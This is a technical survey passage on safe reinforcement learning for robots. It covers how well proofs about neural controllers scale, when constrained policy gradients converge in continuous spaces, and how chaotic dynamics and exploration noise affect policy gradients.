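The most common objection to proofs is that they don't scale to real robots. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) compares six tools on 12 standard problems with neural controllers. The table shows the fastest proof by any tool for a selection of these problems.

| System | State variables | Time steps covered | Fastest proof |
|---|---|---|---|
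| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 2.4 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 13.3 s |
| Navigation, first version | 4 | 30 | 265 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | none |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | none |

The number of variables is not the only difficulty, since every tool failed on a docking problem with just four. Akinwande and colleagues' tool could handle an airplane model with 12, bounding all possible motions over 20 steps in 14.6 seconds, although the controller turned out to violate its specification. All these results cover only a limited number of fixed time steps, and not the continuous motion between them.

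Proofs that hold for unlimited time have been completed for smaller systems. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) trained a working controller for a quadrotor with 12 variables but reported difficulty verifying high-dimensional systems. It did prove that a six-variable quadrotor never leaves a certain region under its controller. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) completed proofs for a system with five variables under random disturbances in continuous time. In *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026), interval verification took between 2 minutes and an hour per case on a laptop, but the region proved for a quadrotor was negligible. The region had to exclude every state with zero thrust, and its size was limited because the certificate has low values at some of those states.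 The verified region was smaller still, because checking the next larger one needed too many cells. The Lyapunov benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) is still a 2D quadrotor, with a small neural network in place of its true dynamics. By comparison, the humanoid on which CPO trained had 102 state variables.

Defenders of verification reply that a uniform grid greatly overstates the computation needed. With a spacing of 0.01, a six-dimensional unit cube has a trillion cells, which would take 12 days to check at a million per second. Shi and colleagues verified their six-variable quadrotor in 49 seconds, because branch-and-bound splits only the cells that are hard to verify, and their training had left few of these. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses second derivatives to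 get better bounds, so halving a cell's width cuts the error to a quarter.

This reply is convincing for systems with about six variables. For larger ones it is still mostly speculative, because the number of difficult cells can grow exponentially. *SCORE* (2026) handled a system with 500 variables, but only by replacing proof with statistical sampling. A more practical option is to verify only a simple backup controller, as REVEL does, or a reduced model that contains only the variables relevant to a collision. With a reduced model, the engineer must also bound how far the real robot can depart from it.

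As with filters, a proof no longer holds if the disturbances exceed their assumed bounds. The verifier can allow for larger disturbances by treating them as extra inputs, but each one adds a dimension to the box. A certificate also applies to only one machine and one policy. If the drone gets a heavier camera, the engineer has to check the certificate again, or use a method like *VeRecycle* (2025) to find out which of the old guarantees still hold.

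## Do constrained policy gradients converge in continuous spaces?

Unlike filters and certificates, constrained policy gradients don't need a model of the machine, but training may not reach a policy that satisfies the constraint. Gradient steps can stop at a poor policy that no small change improves, and a Lagrange multiplier can keep the policy alternating between satisfying and violating the constraint forever.

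Convergence theorems give conditions under which neither failure occurs. In continuous spaces, the clearest results concern linear systems without safety constraints. Newer theorems cover constrained problems with more general dynamics, but they replace linearity with assumptions that neural networks don't generally satisfy.

### The linear quadratic regulator

In the linear quadratic regulator, a basic problem of control theory, the dynamics are linear, x′ = Ax + Bu, and the controller minimises the sum over time of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, which penalises distance from the target and control effort. Here "cost" means this sum, not a safety cost. The best policy is linear, u = −Kx, and an engineer who knows A and B can compute K directly. A policy-gradient method instead starts from another K and improves it step by step.

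This could fail because the cost is not a convex function of K. For example, suppose a drone moves in a plane and each action adds directly to its position. One policy moves it from (x, y) to (4y, 0), and another moves it to (0, 4x). Both bring it to the target at (0, 0) within two steps. The average of the two policies moves it to (2y, 2x), which doubles its distance from the target at every step, so the average has infinite cost even though both original policies have finite cost.

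Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved that gradient descent still reaches the best policy. Their proof rests on gradient domination:

C(K) − C(K*) ≤ M ‖∇C(K)‖².

C(K) is the cost of policy K, K* is the best policy and M is a constant that depends on the problem. A small gradient thus guarantees a nearly optimal cost, so there are no bad local optima. This is because the gradient is a product of two matrices, 2EΣ. E is zero only for the best policy. Σ is the sum of xxᵀ along the trajectories, and it is invertible if the starting positions vary in every direction. The gradient can then be zero only if E is zero.

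The corridor gives a case with one parameter. Suppose there is no wind, both penalties have weight 1, and the starting position has a mean square of 1. The position shrinks by a factor of 1 − k per step, so the squared positions add up to 1/(2k − k²), and the total cost is

C(k) = (1 + k²) / (2k − k²).

With wind, the long-run average cost is proportional to the same expression. The minimum cost is 1.618, at k = 0.618. M is 1.17, so when the gradient is 0.1, the cost is within 0.012 of the minimum.

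### Steps that destabilise the system

The cost is infinite when k is outside the range from 0 to 2, because the drone never settles. Near the ends of that range the cost curve is extremely steep, so the step size is critical. At k = 0.1 the gradient is −49. A step size of 0.01 moves k to 0.59, close to the optimum. A step size of 0.05 moves it to about 2.6, where a drone that starts 0.1 from the centre hits a wall within six time steps. A single long step can therefore make the controller unstable, even though the curve has no bad local optimum and is convex with one parameter.

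A good step size for one starting policy can be far too large for another. At k = 0.01 the gradient is about −5,000, and one update with any step size above 0.0004 destabilises the drone. In Fazel and colleagues' theorem, the permitted step size therefore shrinks as the starting policy's cost grows. They also studied the natural policy gradient, which here divides the gradient by the sum of squared positions. With a step size of 0.05, one update then moves k from 0.1 to 0.57 instead of 2.6. They proved that this version converges considerably faster, although its step size must also be smaller when the starting cost is high.

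The starting policy must have a finite cost, which means it must already stabilise the system. At k = −0.1, the cost is infinite, so there is no gradient to follow. Fazel and colleagues suspect that the need for a stabilising starting policy may be inherent to local search. Learning on a real machine similarly requires a safe starting policy.

When A and B are unknown, Fazel and colleagues' algorithm estimates the gradient from trials. It adds a random matrix of fixed norm to K, runs the altered policy for a set number of steps, and multiplies the resulting cost by that matrix. The scaled average of these products over many runs approximates the gradient. The amount of data required grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the desired accuracy. Fazel and colleagues altered K instead of adding noise to the actions mainly because this was easier to analyse, so their theorem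 doesn't directly cover the usual policy gradient estimate, which relies on action noise.

### Deadlines, wind and small nonlinearities

Hambly, Xu and Yang's *Policy Gradient Methods for the Noisy Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2021) extended the convergence result to problems with random disturbances and a fixed deadline. With a deadline, the best gain changes over time. In the corridor it is 0.5 at the last step, 0.6 one step earlier and 0.615 two steps earlier, and it approaches 0.618 further from the deadline. A deadline also keeps the cost of an unstable policy finite, so Fazel and colleagues suggest it as the simplest way to avoid needing a stable starting policy.

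Hambly and colleagues also prove convergence when constraints apply directly to the policy. After each step, their algorithm moves the gains back to the nearest permitted values. If the corridor's gain had to stay between 0.2 and 1, the algorithm would move it back to 1 after the jump to 2.6. But the engineer has to know the acceptable gains in advance, whereas a CMDP limits a cost that the algorithm has to measure.

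Real machines are rarely linear. Han, Razaviyayn and Xu (2024), in *Policy gradient converges to the globally optimal policy for nearly linear-quadratic regulators*, add a nonlinear term:

x′ = Ax + Cφ(x) + Bu.

The function φ is known and must change slowly with x. Even then, the cost may have many bad local minima, so the starting policy matters. Han and colleagues first estimate A, B and C from random actions, then solve the linear problem and correct for the nonlinear term. For example, if a draught in the corridor pushes the drone by C sin x per step, the starting policy is u = −0.618(x + C sin x). If the nonlinearity is small enough, the cost is strongly convex in a region that contains both this policy and the best one, and gradient descent converges quickly.

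In this method, the fitted model provides a nearly optimal controller before the first gradient step, and the policy gradient only refines it. For a walking robot, contact with the floor affects the dynamics too much to be treated as a small correction to a linear model, and the engineer seldom knows φ.

### Zero duality gap

Adding a cost limit raises the question of whether a Lagrange multiplier can solve the constrained problem. For any λ ≥ 0, let D(λ) be the highest value of J − λ(J_C − d) that any policy achieves. D(λ) is at least the best reward within the limit, because −λ(J_C − d) is never negative for a policy that meets the limit. If the lowest value of D(λ) equals that best reward, the duality gap is zero.

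Suppose a drone can make a delivery by a fast route, with a reward of 10 and 40 unsafe steps, or by a slow route, with a reward of 4 and 10 unsafe steps. Unsafe steps are limited to an average of 25. Choosing each route half the time meets this limit and gives an average reward of 7, the highest possible within it. The Lagrangian is 10 − 15λ for the fast route and 4 + 15λ for the slow one. The larger of the two is lowest at λ = 0.2, where both equal 7, so the duality gap is zero.

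Yet at the best multiplier, λ = 0.2, the fast route, the slow route and every mixture of them have the same Lagrangian value. An algorithm that maximises the Lagrangian may therefore return any of them, including the fast route, which has 40 unsafe steps. It always returns the fast route when λ is slightly below 0.2 and the slow route when λ is slightly above it.

The difficulty disappears if only one policy maximises the Lagrangian. Suppose the drone in the corridor must stay as close to the centre as possible while keeping its average squared action to at most a quarter of the wind's variance. The best permitted gain is 0.4 and the best multiplier is 3.75. At that multiplier, only a gain of 0.4 maximises the Lagrangian, so the maximisation gives a policy that meets the limit exactly.

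Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that the gap is zero for stochastic policies. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) explains that the proof describes each policy by how often it visits every state and action. These frequencies form a convex set, because mixing two policies mixes their frequencies. The frequencies of deterministic policies alone don't form a convex set. If the drone must always take the same route, the best reward within the limit is 4, while the lowest D(λ) is still 7, so the gap is 3.

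Rozada and colleagues show that deterministic policies are still enough in many continuous problems. They assume non-atomicity, which means that each individual state has zero probability of being the starting state or the next state. The drone can then choose its route based on its random starting position, taking the fast route if it starts right of centre and the slow one otherwise. If both sides are equally likely, this deterministic policy also earns 7 with an average of 25 unsafe steps. Non-atomicity is a mild assumption for a machine with continuous random disturbances, but it fails if the machine always starts in the same state.

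### Convergence of the final policy

Many theorems about primal-dual methods concern a mixture policy, which picks one of the policies from training at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that a mixture policy requires storing every policy, and that it satisfies the constraint only on average over the random choice. In the idealised Lagrangian run described earlier, costs averaged exactly 25 over a cycle, but a third of the policies exceeded the limit. Engineers normally deploy the last policy, so they need last-iterate convergence, a guarantee that the final policy approaches the optimum.

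Researchers usually obtain it by regularisation. One version adds (ω/2)λ² to the Lagrangian, which changes the multiplier's update to

λ ← max(0, λ + K_I (J_C − d − ωλ)).

The multiplier now loses a fraction K_I·ω of its value each round, so old violations gradually stop affecting it. For a fixed policy, the best multiplier becomes max(0, J_C − d)/ω, which grows in proportion to the violation instead of jumping from zero to its maximum.

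In the idealised run, the oscillations never shrank. With ω = 1, they shrink by about 5 per cent per round, and the cost settles at 26 instead of 25. With ω = 5, they shrink by about 29 per cent per round, but the cost settles at 30. A larger ω damps the oscillations faster but leaves a larger permanent violation. The algorithm needs a small ω to approach the true constrained optimum, so it converges slowly.

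### D-PGPD

Rozada and colleagues' algorithm, D-PGPD (deterministic policy gradient primal-dual), trains a deterministic policy directly. It regularises the multiplier and also penalises large actions. In every state, the new action is the one that maximises

A(s,a) − ‖a − π(s)‖² / (2η),

where A is the combined advantage for reward, cost and action penalty, and π(s) is the old action. The second term keeps the new action close to the old one, and a smaller η keeps it closer. The algorithm updates the multiplier at the same time with the same step size.

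Besides non-atomicity, the theory requires that some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin and that the value functions don't change too quickly with the action. Its most restrictive assumption is that the action value is concave in the action, at least after subtracting τ₀‖a‖². This holds with τ₀ = 0 for linear dynamics with concave quadratic rewards.

An obstacle can easily break concavity. For example, when a drone is flying towards a pole, steering left (a = −0.5) or right (a = 0.5) might have a value of 10, while flying straight on (a = 0) has a value of −100. A concave function would be at least 10 at a = 0. Restoring concavity requires a τ₀ of at least 440. The guaranteed bound on the gap to the best reward then includes τ₀ times the discounted sum of squared actions, which training cannot reduce.

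Even when concavity holds, the proven rate is very slow. For a final error of ε in reward and constraint, η must be proportional to ε⁴, and the algorithm needs on the order of ε⁻⁶ iterations. If it has to learn the action values from samples, each iteration needs about ε⁻¹² samples, partly because the quantity it fits contains the factor 1/η. The total is of order ε⁻¹⁸, so halving the error takes 262,144 times as many trajectories. Rozada and colleagues describe this as the first sample-complexity result for constrained problems in continuous spaces and acknowledge that it could be improved. Montenegro and colleagues also give this figure for D-PGPD and call it unsatisfactory.

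The figure is an upper bound, and D-PGPD can do much better in practice. Rozada and colleagues tested it for 40,000 iterations on a simulated robot that had to reach a point without moving too fast, and for 10,000 iterations on controlling the speed of a fluid. In both tests, its oscillations died down and it reached a policy that satisfied the constraint. An ordinary dual method earned similar rewards but kept oscillating, and its last policy violated the constraint. Both algorithms used linear function approximation, so the tests don't show how D-PGPD would work with a neural network.

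### C-PG and gradient domination

Montenegro and colleagues' algorithm, C-PG, regularises only the multiplier and can handle several constraints. In place of concavity, they assume a weak form of gradient domination. Let F(θ, λ) be the negative of the ordinary Lagrangian, so that lower is better. For every policy and every permitted multiplier, they require

‖∇F‖^ψ ≥ α (F − min F) − β, with ψ between 1 and 2.

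The linear quadratic regulator satisfies the corresponding condition for its cost with ψ = 2 and β = 0. If β is positive, the gradient can be zero at a suboptimal policy, and the theorem guarantees convergence only to within β/α of the optimum.

The theorem also assumes that the Lagrangian has a saddle point, that the return and costs are smooth functions of the parameters, and that the gradient estimates are unbiased with bounded variance. The rate doesn't depend on the number of states or actions, so the result applies to continuous spaces. The table gives the factor by which the required work grows when the permitted error halves, ignoring logarithmic terms.

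| Method | Exact gradients | Sampled gradients |
|---|---|---|
| D-PGPD | 64 | 262,144 |
| C-PG, ψ = 1 | 4 | 64 |
| C-PG, ψ = 2 | 2 | 16 |

C-PG's advantage is large, but the two algorithms rely on different assumptions. The gap between exact and sampled gradients comes partly from ω, which must shrink with ε. A small ω permits large multipliers, which amplify gradient noise. The theory then requires a policy step size smaller than the multiplier's by a factor of order ω², or about 10,000 times smaller for ω = 0.01, ignoring constants.

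The final policy may still exceed the limit slightly. In the earlier problem of maximising 2x subject to x ≤ 1, the Lagrange multiplier is 2, and with ω = 0.1 the regularised solution is x = 1.2. Montenegro and colleagues bound the part of the violation caused by regularisation by ω times the multiplier, which here equals the actual violation of 0.2. They suggest lowering the limit in advance to compensate. A limit of 0.8 gives x = 1, as intended, but the designer needs an estimate of the multiplier to choose that limit.

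### Switching off the noise

C-PG explores with random noise and can then deploy a deterministic policy. The action-based version adds fresh noise to every action. The parameter-based version adds noise to the policy's parameters once per episode, so in the corridor the drone would fly a whole episode with a gain of, say, 0.53 instead of 0.5.

Removing the noise changes both the reward and the safety cost. Montenegro and colleagues prove that each changes by at most

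L σ √d.

Here σ is the size of the noise, and L measures how sensitive the result is to changes in the actions or parameters. For action noise, d is the number of action components, and for parameter noise it is the number of parameters. √d is 2 for action noise on a robot with four motors, but about 71 for parameter noise on a network with 5,000 parameters, so parameter noise suits small policies. The drawback of action noise is that L grows with the length of the episode.

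Reducing the exploration noise σ makes the change at deployment smaller but the gradient estimates noisier. The bound on their variance is proportional to 1/σ², so halving σ requires four times as many episodes to keep the same bound. The full deployment bound also contains the largest permitted multiplier, which grows like 1/ω. If ω shrinks in proportion to the error ε, σ has to shrink roughly as ε² to keep the total loss of order ε. By these bounds, a tenfold smaller error requires about 100 times less noise, and hence about 10,000 times as many episodes to keep the same bound on gradient variance.

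These results don't cover the left-or-right problem described earlier, where switching off the randomness removed all protection. The damage in that problem jumps when the action changes from left to right, so no finite L exists. The bound is useful for a machine that responds smoothly, but only if the engineer can estimate L. The engineer can then lower the cost limit by Lσ√d before training, so that the noise-free policy still meets the original limit.

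### The result of October 2026

Lu and colleagues (October 2026) obtain last-iterate convergence with fewer assumptions, but mainly for finite sets of states and actions. They add an entropy bonus, a small reward for randomness weighted by τ, to remove ties between policies.

In the delivery example, suppose the multiplier is 0.19 instead of the ideal 0.2. Without the bonus, the best policy always takes the fast route and has 40 unsafe steps. With τ = 1, it takes the fast route 57 per cent of the time and averages 27 unsafe steps. With τ = 0.1, it takes the fast route 95 per cent of the time and averages 39. The bonus makes the average number of unsafe steps change gradually with the multiplier, but the policy becomes very sensitive to the multiplier again as τ shrinks towards zero.

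A multiplier method could find the best policy almost exactly before each change of λ, but this takes many policy updates. Lu and colleagues prove that a fixed number K of updates is enough. Each round starts from the previous policy, which is still nearly right because λ has changed only slightly. With a suitable starting policy, the total number of gradient evaluations is of order

ε^−(2 + 3/2^K).

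For K = 1 the exponent is −3.5, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many evaluations. For K = 3, it takes about 5 times as many.

The method prepares its starting policy by nearly solving the problem with λ = 0, which removes the safety cost. It therefore trains this policy without regard to safety, which is harmless in a simulator but rules out using the algorithm unmodified on a real machine.

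Earlier last-iterate results for finite problems often required every state to have a positive probability of being the starting state. Lu and colleagues remove this condition, which is an improvement for machines that always start in the same place. They also extend the theorem to log-linear policies, in which the logarithm of an action's probability is, up to a constant, a weighted sum of fixed features. These features must be able to represent every action value with an error of order ε⁴, which is about 0.0001 for ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors. The extension does not cover neural networks that learn their features during training. Lu and colleagues leave general function approximation and large control tasks to future work.

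### Do neural policies meet the conditions?

The zero-duality-gap theorem applies to the set of all policies, but a network of fixed size can represent only some of them. Averaging the parameters of two networks also doesn't average their behaviour. A network that could learn only the fast route or the slow route would have the gap of 3 found above. A larger network can come closer to representing all policies, but the theorem doesn't specify the size needed. C-PG's theorem instead assumes that a saddle point exists within the chosen class of policies.

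Gradient domination is harder to defend. Montenegro and colleagues give a sufficient condition for it, that every direction in parameter space has at least a minimum effect on the policy's action probabilities. Networks with ReLU units, max(0, z), violate this condition. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the policy unchanged, so at least one direction has no effect. Lu and colleagues note that even log-linear policies fail the condition. They also object that C-PG's rate in the finite case depends on constants that may be unbounded.

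Gradient domination can hold even when a sufficient condition for it fails, but local optima limit what the theorem can guarantee. Suppose a policy steers the drone around the long side of a building, no small change to the policy improves it, and the short side would earn 3 more. The gradient is zero there, so the inequality requires β/α to be at least 3. C-PG's theorem can still apply, but its error bound is then at least as large as the loss from taking the long side.

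Without concavity or gradient domination, theorems usually guarantee at most a stationary point, as with the truncated policies of Suttle and colleagues. Neural policies often reach good solutions anyway, and the theorems suggest useful changes to practical algorithms, such as regularising the multiplier. These are reasons to try the methods, but they don't show that a particular training run has converged.

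### Convergence to a safe average

Even if every assumption holds, D-PGPD, C-PG and Lu and colleagues' method converge only to a policy that satisfies an expected-cost constraint. The deterministic delivery policy described above is optimal and averages exactly 25 unsafe steps, yet every flight that starts right of centre has 40. The constraint permits this, so even perfect optimisation would not prevent it.

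C-PG's guarantee also bounds only the average violation over training runs. If the bound is 0.5, up to one run in ten could still end with a policy whose cost exceeds the limit by 5 or more. An engineer who trains only once therefore has to measure the final policy's cost separately. These theorems can also hold even if the policies tried during training are unsafe.

If the cost counts only the first unsafe step of each episode, a convergent algorithm would enforce a chance constraint. But gradient domination is less plausible with this cost, because the gradient of the failure probability is almost zero when nearly every episode fails, as in the corridor with a gain of 0.14.

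## When the gradient is unreliable

The convergence theorems assume that the expected return changes smoothly with the policy's parameters. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, argue that this assumption fails in many continuous control problems. In a chaotic system, a tiny change in the policy eventually produces a completely different trajectory. If the trajectories separate faster than discounting shrinks the weight of later steps, the expected return can be continuous but too jagged to have a gradient anywhere.

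### Chaos against discounting

Let Δ(t) be the distance at step t between two trajectories that start very close together. In a chaotic system this distance grows roughly like e^(λt), until it is as large as the region in which the system moves. The growth rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent:

λ = lim (1/t) ln( Δ(t)/Δ(0) ),

where Δ(0) first shrinks to zero and t then goes to infinity. If the rate depends on the direction of the initial difference, λ is the largest rate.

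The Hölder exponent measures how jagged a function is. A function f is α-Hölder at x if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C|x − y|^α for some constant C and all y near x. The Hölder exponent is the largest α for which this holds. If the exponent is below 1, f has no derivative at x. With α = 0.5, for example, a step 100 times smaller can change f by a tenth as much, so the measured slope keeps growing as the step shrinks.

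Wang and colleagues connect the two exponents for deterministic policies and dynamics. An initial difference δ reaches size 1 after about T = ln(1/δ)/λ steps. Up to then, the discounted difference at step t is about δe^(λt)γᵗ, which grows with t if

λ > −ln γ.

It reaches γᵀ at step T. After that the trajectories can't move further apart, so the remaining steps add at most a fixed multiple of γᵀ. The total change is therefore proportional to γᵀ, which equals δ^α with

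α = −ln γ / λ.

A small change in the policy's parameters grows in the same way, so this exponent applies to J(θ) too.

With γ = 0.99, −ln γ is 0.01005. The condition holds when small differences grow by more than about 1 per cent per time step, which means they double in fewer than 69 time steps. If they double every 10 time steps, λ is 0.069 and α is 0.145. Halving the change in return can then require a parameter step 119 times smaller.

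One of Wang and colleagues' examples amounts to a drone in the corridor that steers away from the centre. Suppose there is no wind or exploration noise, k = −0.1, the walls stop the drone harmlessly, and the penalty at each step equals the drone's distance from the centre. The distance grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, so λ = 0.095 and α = 0.105. A drone that starts exactly at the centre stays there and receives no penalty. If it starts a millionth off centre, it reaches a wall after 145 steps, and its total penalty is 26 out of a maximum of 100. Starting a million times closer to the centre only reduces the total to 6.

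### How strong is the evidence for fractals?

The cost in this example is badly behaved only at the centre, whereas a fractal objective is badly behaved almost everywhere. The theorem limits how jagged J can be but doesn't prove that J is fractal. The corridor example shows that this limit can't be improved in general. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a constant cost gives a flat objective however chaotic the dynamics are, so the evidence for fractal objectives in practice has to come from experiments.

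The simplest example uses the logistic map, s′ = θs(1 − s), with θ as the policy parameter. At θ = 4, a small difference in the state doubles at each step on average. A difference of one billionth therefore grows to the scale of the state's full range in about 30 steps, when the discount weight is still 0.74. Wang and colleagues plotted the total cost for θ between 3.3 and 3.9. The curve became rougher as the discount factor γ rose, and it fluctuated sharply even within a very small interval of θ.

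They then estimated a policy gradient for randomly initialised neural policies on three simulated machines and measured the noise-free cost at tiny steps along it. For an inverted pendulum, which is not chaotic, the cost followed an almost straight line. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum known to be chaotic, the cost curve grew rougher as γ increased and looked completely non-differentiable at γ = 0.99. For a one-legged hopper, the curve was nearly straight at γ = 0.8 and jagged at γ = 0.99.

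An engineer can test for such landscapes by sampling:

1. Draw many parameter vectors from a normal distribution with mean θ₀ and standard deviation σ.
2. Measure J for each and compute the variance.
3. Repeat for several values of σ and plot the logarithm of the variance against the logarithm of σ.

If J is smooth at θ₀, the standard deviation of J shrinks in proportion to σ, so the log-log plot of variance against σ has a slope of about 2. If J has a Hölder exponent α there, the slope is about 2α. The slope for the pendulum was 1.98. For the acrobot, Wang and colleagues estimated α at 0.43, even with γ = 0.9, so cutting σ tenfold reduces the standard deviation of J by a factor of only 2.7.

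The test can't show what happens below the smallest σ tried. Wang and colleagues also summed only 1,000 steps, and they note that the objective is provably smooth over a finite horizon with differentiable dynamics. A gradient then exists, but it may be useless because it doesn't predict the effect of a realistic update. With λ = 0.1, it can be as large as 10³⁹ and predict the effect only of parameter changes smaller than about 10⁻⁴³. *Temporal horizons in forecasting* (2025) derives a similar result for forecasting models, showing that their training loss in chaotic systems gets exponentially rougher as the horizon grows.

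The condition on λ is easy to meet. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured Lyapunov exponents for trained controllers on seven simulated tasks. With Dreamer V3, which learns a model of its environment, all seven exponents exceeded 0.01005. The table lists three of them, each with the α that the theory implies for γ = 0.99.

| Task | λ | Steps for a difference to double | α |
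|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | 0.015 | 47 | 0.67 |
| Cheetah run | 0.034 | 21 | 0.30 |
| Walker stand | 0.169 | 4 | 0.06 |

Without a controller, the exponents were zero, so the learned policies had made the systems chaotic. Two other algorithms produced stable motion on the simple tasks but chaotic motion on the walker and cheetah. In one test, changing the walker's initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees visibly changed its motion after 50 steps and also changed the total reward.

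Young and Pugeault also added a penalty on the spread between predicted futures. The penalty lowered the exponent on six of the seven tasks with similar reward, but only one exponent fell below the threshold.

### Exploration noise as smoothing

Policy gradients often succeed on these same tasks. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, explain this by the exploration noise. A Gaussian policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ has an expected value in state s of

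L(μ, σ²) = ∫ Q(s,a) N(a; μ, σ²) da,

where N is the normal density. This is a weighted average of Q over nearby actions, and such an average is smooth in μ even if Q is fractal. Mathematicians call the operation mollification. It obeys the heat equation, with σ² in the role of time: noise blurs Q as heat spreading along a metal bar evens out its temperature.

In the corridor with k = −0.1 and exploration noise of 0.2, the first action typically moves the drone 0.2 from where it would otherwise go. A starting displacement of a millionth therefore changes the expected total cost by at most 0.0002, compared with 26 without noise.

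The smoothness bound used earlier for Gaussian policies also holds for chaotic dynamics, although it weakens as the noise shrinks. A policy with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise therefore has a gradient, but the deterministic policy that the engineer wants to deploy may not have one.

The deterministic policy gradient is more likely to be unreliable because it uses the slope of Q with respect to the action. Q is only α-Hölder in the action, so that slope may not exist. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) adds smoothing to a method of this type.

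### Too little noise and too much

Smoothing removes fine detail first, because a wave of wavelength ℓ in Q keeps a fraction exp(−2π²σ²/ℓ²) of its height. In the table, a ripple of wavelength 0.1 represents chaotic roughness, and a wave of wavelength 2 represents the broad trend that training should follow. The last column gives Wang and colleagues' results at these four noise levels for a simulated hopper that had to learn to stand.

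| Noise σ | Ripple remaining | Broad trend remaining | Hopper training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 95% | 100% | failed |
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 99% | succeeded |
| 0.5 | 0% | 29% | succeeded |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | failed |

Too little noise leaves the objective rough and the gradient pointing in erratic directions, while too much means the policy is optimised for a different problem. The best σ lies in between and depends on the machine. The hopper's noise-free objective was fractal around the initial policy but smooth around the final one, because successful training had moved the policy to a region where the motion was stable.

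Smoothing is most useful for the double pendulum, whose noise-free objective is fractal. Wang and colleagues started from a linear policy that nearly stabilised the pendulum upright. After 50 rounds of training, the policy held it upright, and Q was smooth in the action. They conclude that policy gradients work best for fine-tuning a policy that is already nearly right.

A planar quadrotor shows the opposite. It isn't chaotic, but its two propellers must push almost equally or it flips, so the best policy sits on a narrow spike in the reward. Suppose the spike is 0.01 wide in each of the two motor commands and σ = 0.1, the noise level in the test. Smoothing reduces the spike to 1 per cent of its height, so a low, broad hill elsewhere looks better. Wang and colleagues computed the optimal policy with classical control theory and started training from it, but the reward collapsed after one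 round and never recovered.

Reducing the noise gradually doesn't remove the difficulty. It amounts to running the heat equation backwards, which is ill-posed because tiny errors in the blurred function become huge errors in the original. At σ = 0.05, the blurring shrinks a ripple of height 1 to 0.007, which sampling error can easily hide. As σ shrinks and the ripple returns, small differences between training runs can lead to very different final policies.

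### The safety cost near a loss of balance

The expected cost in a CMDP is a discounted sum along the same trajectories as the return, so it can be just as rough. Methods such as CPO use a gradient to predict how much an update will change the cost, and this prediction can be unreliable where the cost is rough.

Suppose a balancing robot's lean x grows by 10 per cent per step, and its motors can reduce it by at most 0.05 per step. The robot can recover from any lean below 0.5. Above 0.5 it falls, incurring a cost of 1. A fixed push tips the robot to a lean that depends on its policy. If that lean is 0.499, the robot recovers, and both the cost and its gradient are zero. An update that moves the lean to 0.501 makes the robot fall after about 65 steps, with a discounted cost of 0.52, but a linear estimate predicts no change in cost. CPO's worst-case bound still holds for noisy policies, but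 it was already too loose to be useful.

If exploration noise spreads the lean after the push with a standard deviation of 0.01, the robot falls in 46 per cent of trials at a mean lean of 0.499 and 54 per cent at 0.501, ignoring later noise. The gradient now points away from danger. But at a mean lean of 0.46, falls are too rare to show up in a normal batch. The noise also makes the policies at 0.499 and 0.501 look almost equally dangerous, although without noise the robot never falls under the first and always falls under the second. Montenegro and colleagues' bound on the effect of switching off the noise doesn't apply here, because it requires a cost that changes at a limited rate.

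Episodes usually end when the robot falls, which can make the gradient even less reliable. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) points out that this early termination introduces further discontinuities into the objective.

### Smaller steps and better critics

Taking smaller steps helps less than expected on a rough objective. With α = 0.145, a step ten times smaller may reduce the change in value by a factor of only 1.4. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) conclude in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* that the critic has to learn much faster than the policy, because the true value can change sharply after a small policy update while the critic's output changes gradually.

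In one set of experiments, the plain policy gradient, without clipping or a trust region, was given more critic updates per batch. With 50 or more, it matched PPO on three simulated robots and beat it on two, including a humanoid. PPO's default settings already give its critic 320 updates per batch. Under those settings, the policy's probability ratios also go well outside the clipping band, so the band can't fully explain PPO's success. The default settings account for part of the plain gradient's advantage on the two robots where it beat PPO, since PPO did much better there with fewer policy updates per batch. The result suggests that extra updates to the cost critic may also help in safe training, although the experiments had no cost constraints.

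### Replies and other explanations

Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, reply that deterministic chaos is a special case. Real machines have process noise and imprecise sensors, which can smooth the value function as exploration noise does. They prove that the value function is smooth if γK < 1, where K is the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two distributions of states. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Gusts that add to the drone's position don't reduce K. With k = −0.1, K is 1.1 with or without wind, so the condition fails. The same calculation as for exploration noise shows that the wind still smooths the value function, but their theorem doesn't cover this case.

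In experiments on four chaotic tasks, PPO learned about five times faster than two methods based on Q-learning and reached the highest return on three of the tasks. The researchers attribute this to the smoothing effect of random actions. But the experiments used discrete actions, so they don't directly test Gaussian smoothing.

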